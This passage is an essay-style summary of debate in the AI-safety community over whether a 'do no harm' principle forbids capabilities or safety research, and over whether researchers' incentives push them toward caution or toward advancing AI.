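The worry about timelines shares the first two steps. A researcher who lives by "first, do no harm" thinks it is worse to advance AI capabilities than to let a company make the same advance, and that an equal contribution to safety would not make up for it. But the fifth step does not carry over, because a researcher often has some idea whether a paper will make AI systems more capable and whether it will make them safer, while nobody can say whether a trip to the supermarket will help or hurt people in a thousand years.

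This makes the moral rule stronger against ordinary capabilities work and weaker against safety research. Someone who speeds up AI while believing that this endangers everyone can't claim ignorance or say that the expected effects cancel out. A safety researcher can foresee benefits as well as harms, and the harms are usually side effects. Soares's exemption for alignment research relies on almost the same distinction as O'Brien's reply.

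Safety research also fits the way out of the Paralysis Argument that MacAskill and Mogensen recommend, since one of their examples is reducing the risk of human extinction. Taken literally, the argument would forbid going to the supermarket more readily than writing a paper on interpretability. Even people who believe in a strong rule against causing harm usually allow exceptions. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism* gives the example of killing one person to save billions. These people disagree about how large the benefit must be, but by Christiano's pessimistic estimate, a rule would have to count harm more than ten times as heavily as benefit to forbid the average safety project.

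### Whether incentives favour caution or capabilities

All of this assumes that people lean too far towards doing nothing. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture argued that they lean the other way, because capabilities work brings more money and prestige than alignment work. It expected people to find arguments for the better-rewarded side faster, whether or not those arguments are true, and compared this to looking for reasons why it would be all right to steal.

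Rohin Shah accepted this about the wider world but not about alignment researchers. He could think of very little writing that tried to persuade them to advance capabilities: a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post by someone else. Arguments for caution included Grace's long essay and a whole category of LessWrong posts. He later remembered two more arguments for speed, that international politics might get worse and that AGI might help with other dangers, but still thought far more effort had gone into arguments for caution.

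He also listed four incentives that he expected to matter more to many alignment researchers:

- discomfort at the thought of contributing to something that could end humanity
- pressure from effective altruists and rationalists, who give more status to safety work
- a preference for philosophical or mathematical puzzles over the details of engineering
- a wish to do something important, which could favour either kind of work

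Shah said that the second and fourth incentives affected him most, and that the first used to affect him quite a lot. Of the incentives on the other side, the only one that may have affected him much was wishful thinking. He had worked at DeepMind and at a Berkeley AI safety research centre, and he did not dispute that things might be different at Conjecture.

Another commenter felt a strong pull the other way, because capabilities work was easier to fund and more prestigious in the outside world. This person also badly wanted to be wrong about the chance of catastrophe and spent "a lot of willpower" resisting the temptation to believe they were. Conjecture added that alignment researchers often work at AI companies, have friends who build AI and care what those friends think. Shah replied that these researchers were clearly influenced more by their own community, since they believed in a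 serious risk of catastrophe that most of the world thought silly. But he said he would not have objected to the narrower claim that researchers who live among people who admire capabilities work should watch for bias in its favour.

The two sides are compatible on that narrower claim, because people's incentives depend on where they work and who their friends are. A student whose friends all read LessWrong may lose their respect by joining OpenAI, and has no shares to lose by refusing. An engineer who has worked there for four years may lose a lot of money and friends by leaving. Each should be suspicious of a convenient argument for the choice their incentives favor, which is staying away for the student and staying at OpenAI for the engineer.

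Across the whole industry, the bias towards advancing capabilities must be much stronger than the bias towards holding back. Companies pay people very well to advance AI, while the reward for holding back is mostly the approval of a small group. That imbalance doesn't help a beginner who is afraid to start a project, because one student's excessive caution doesn't make an AI company more careful.
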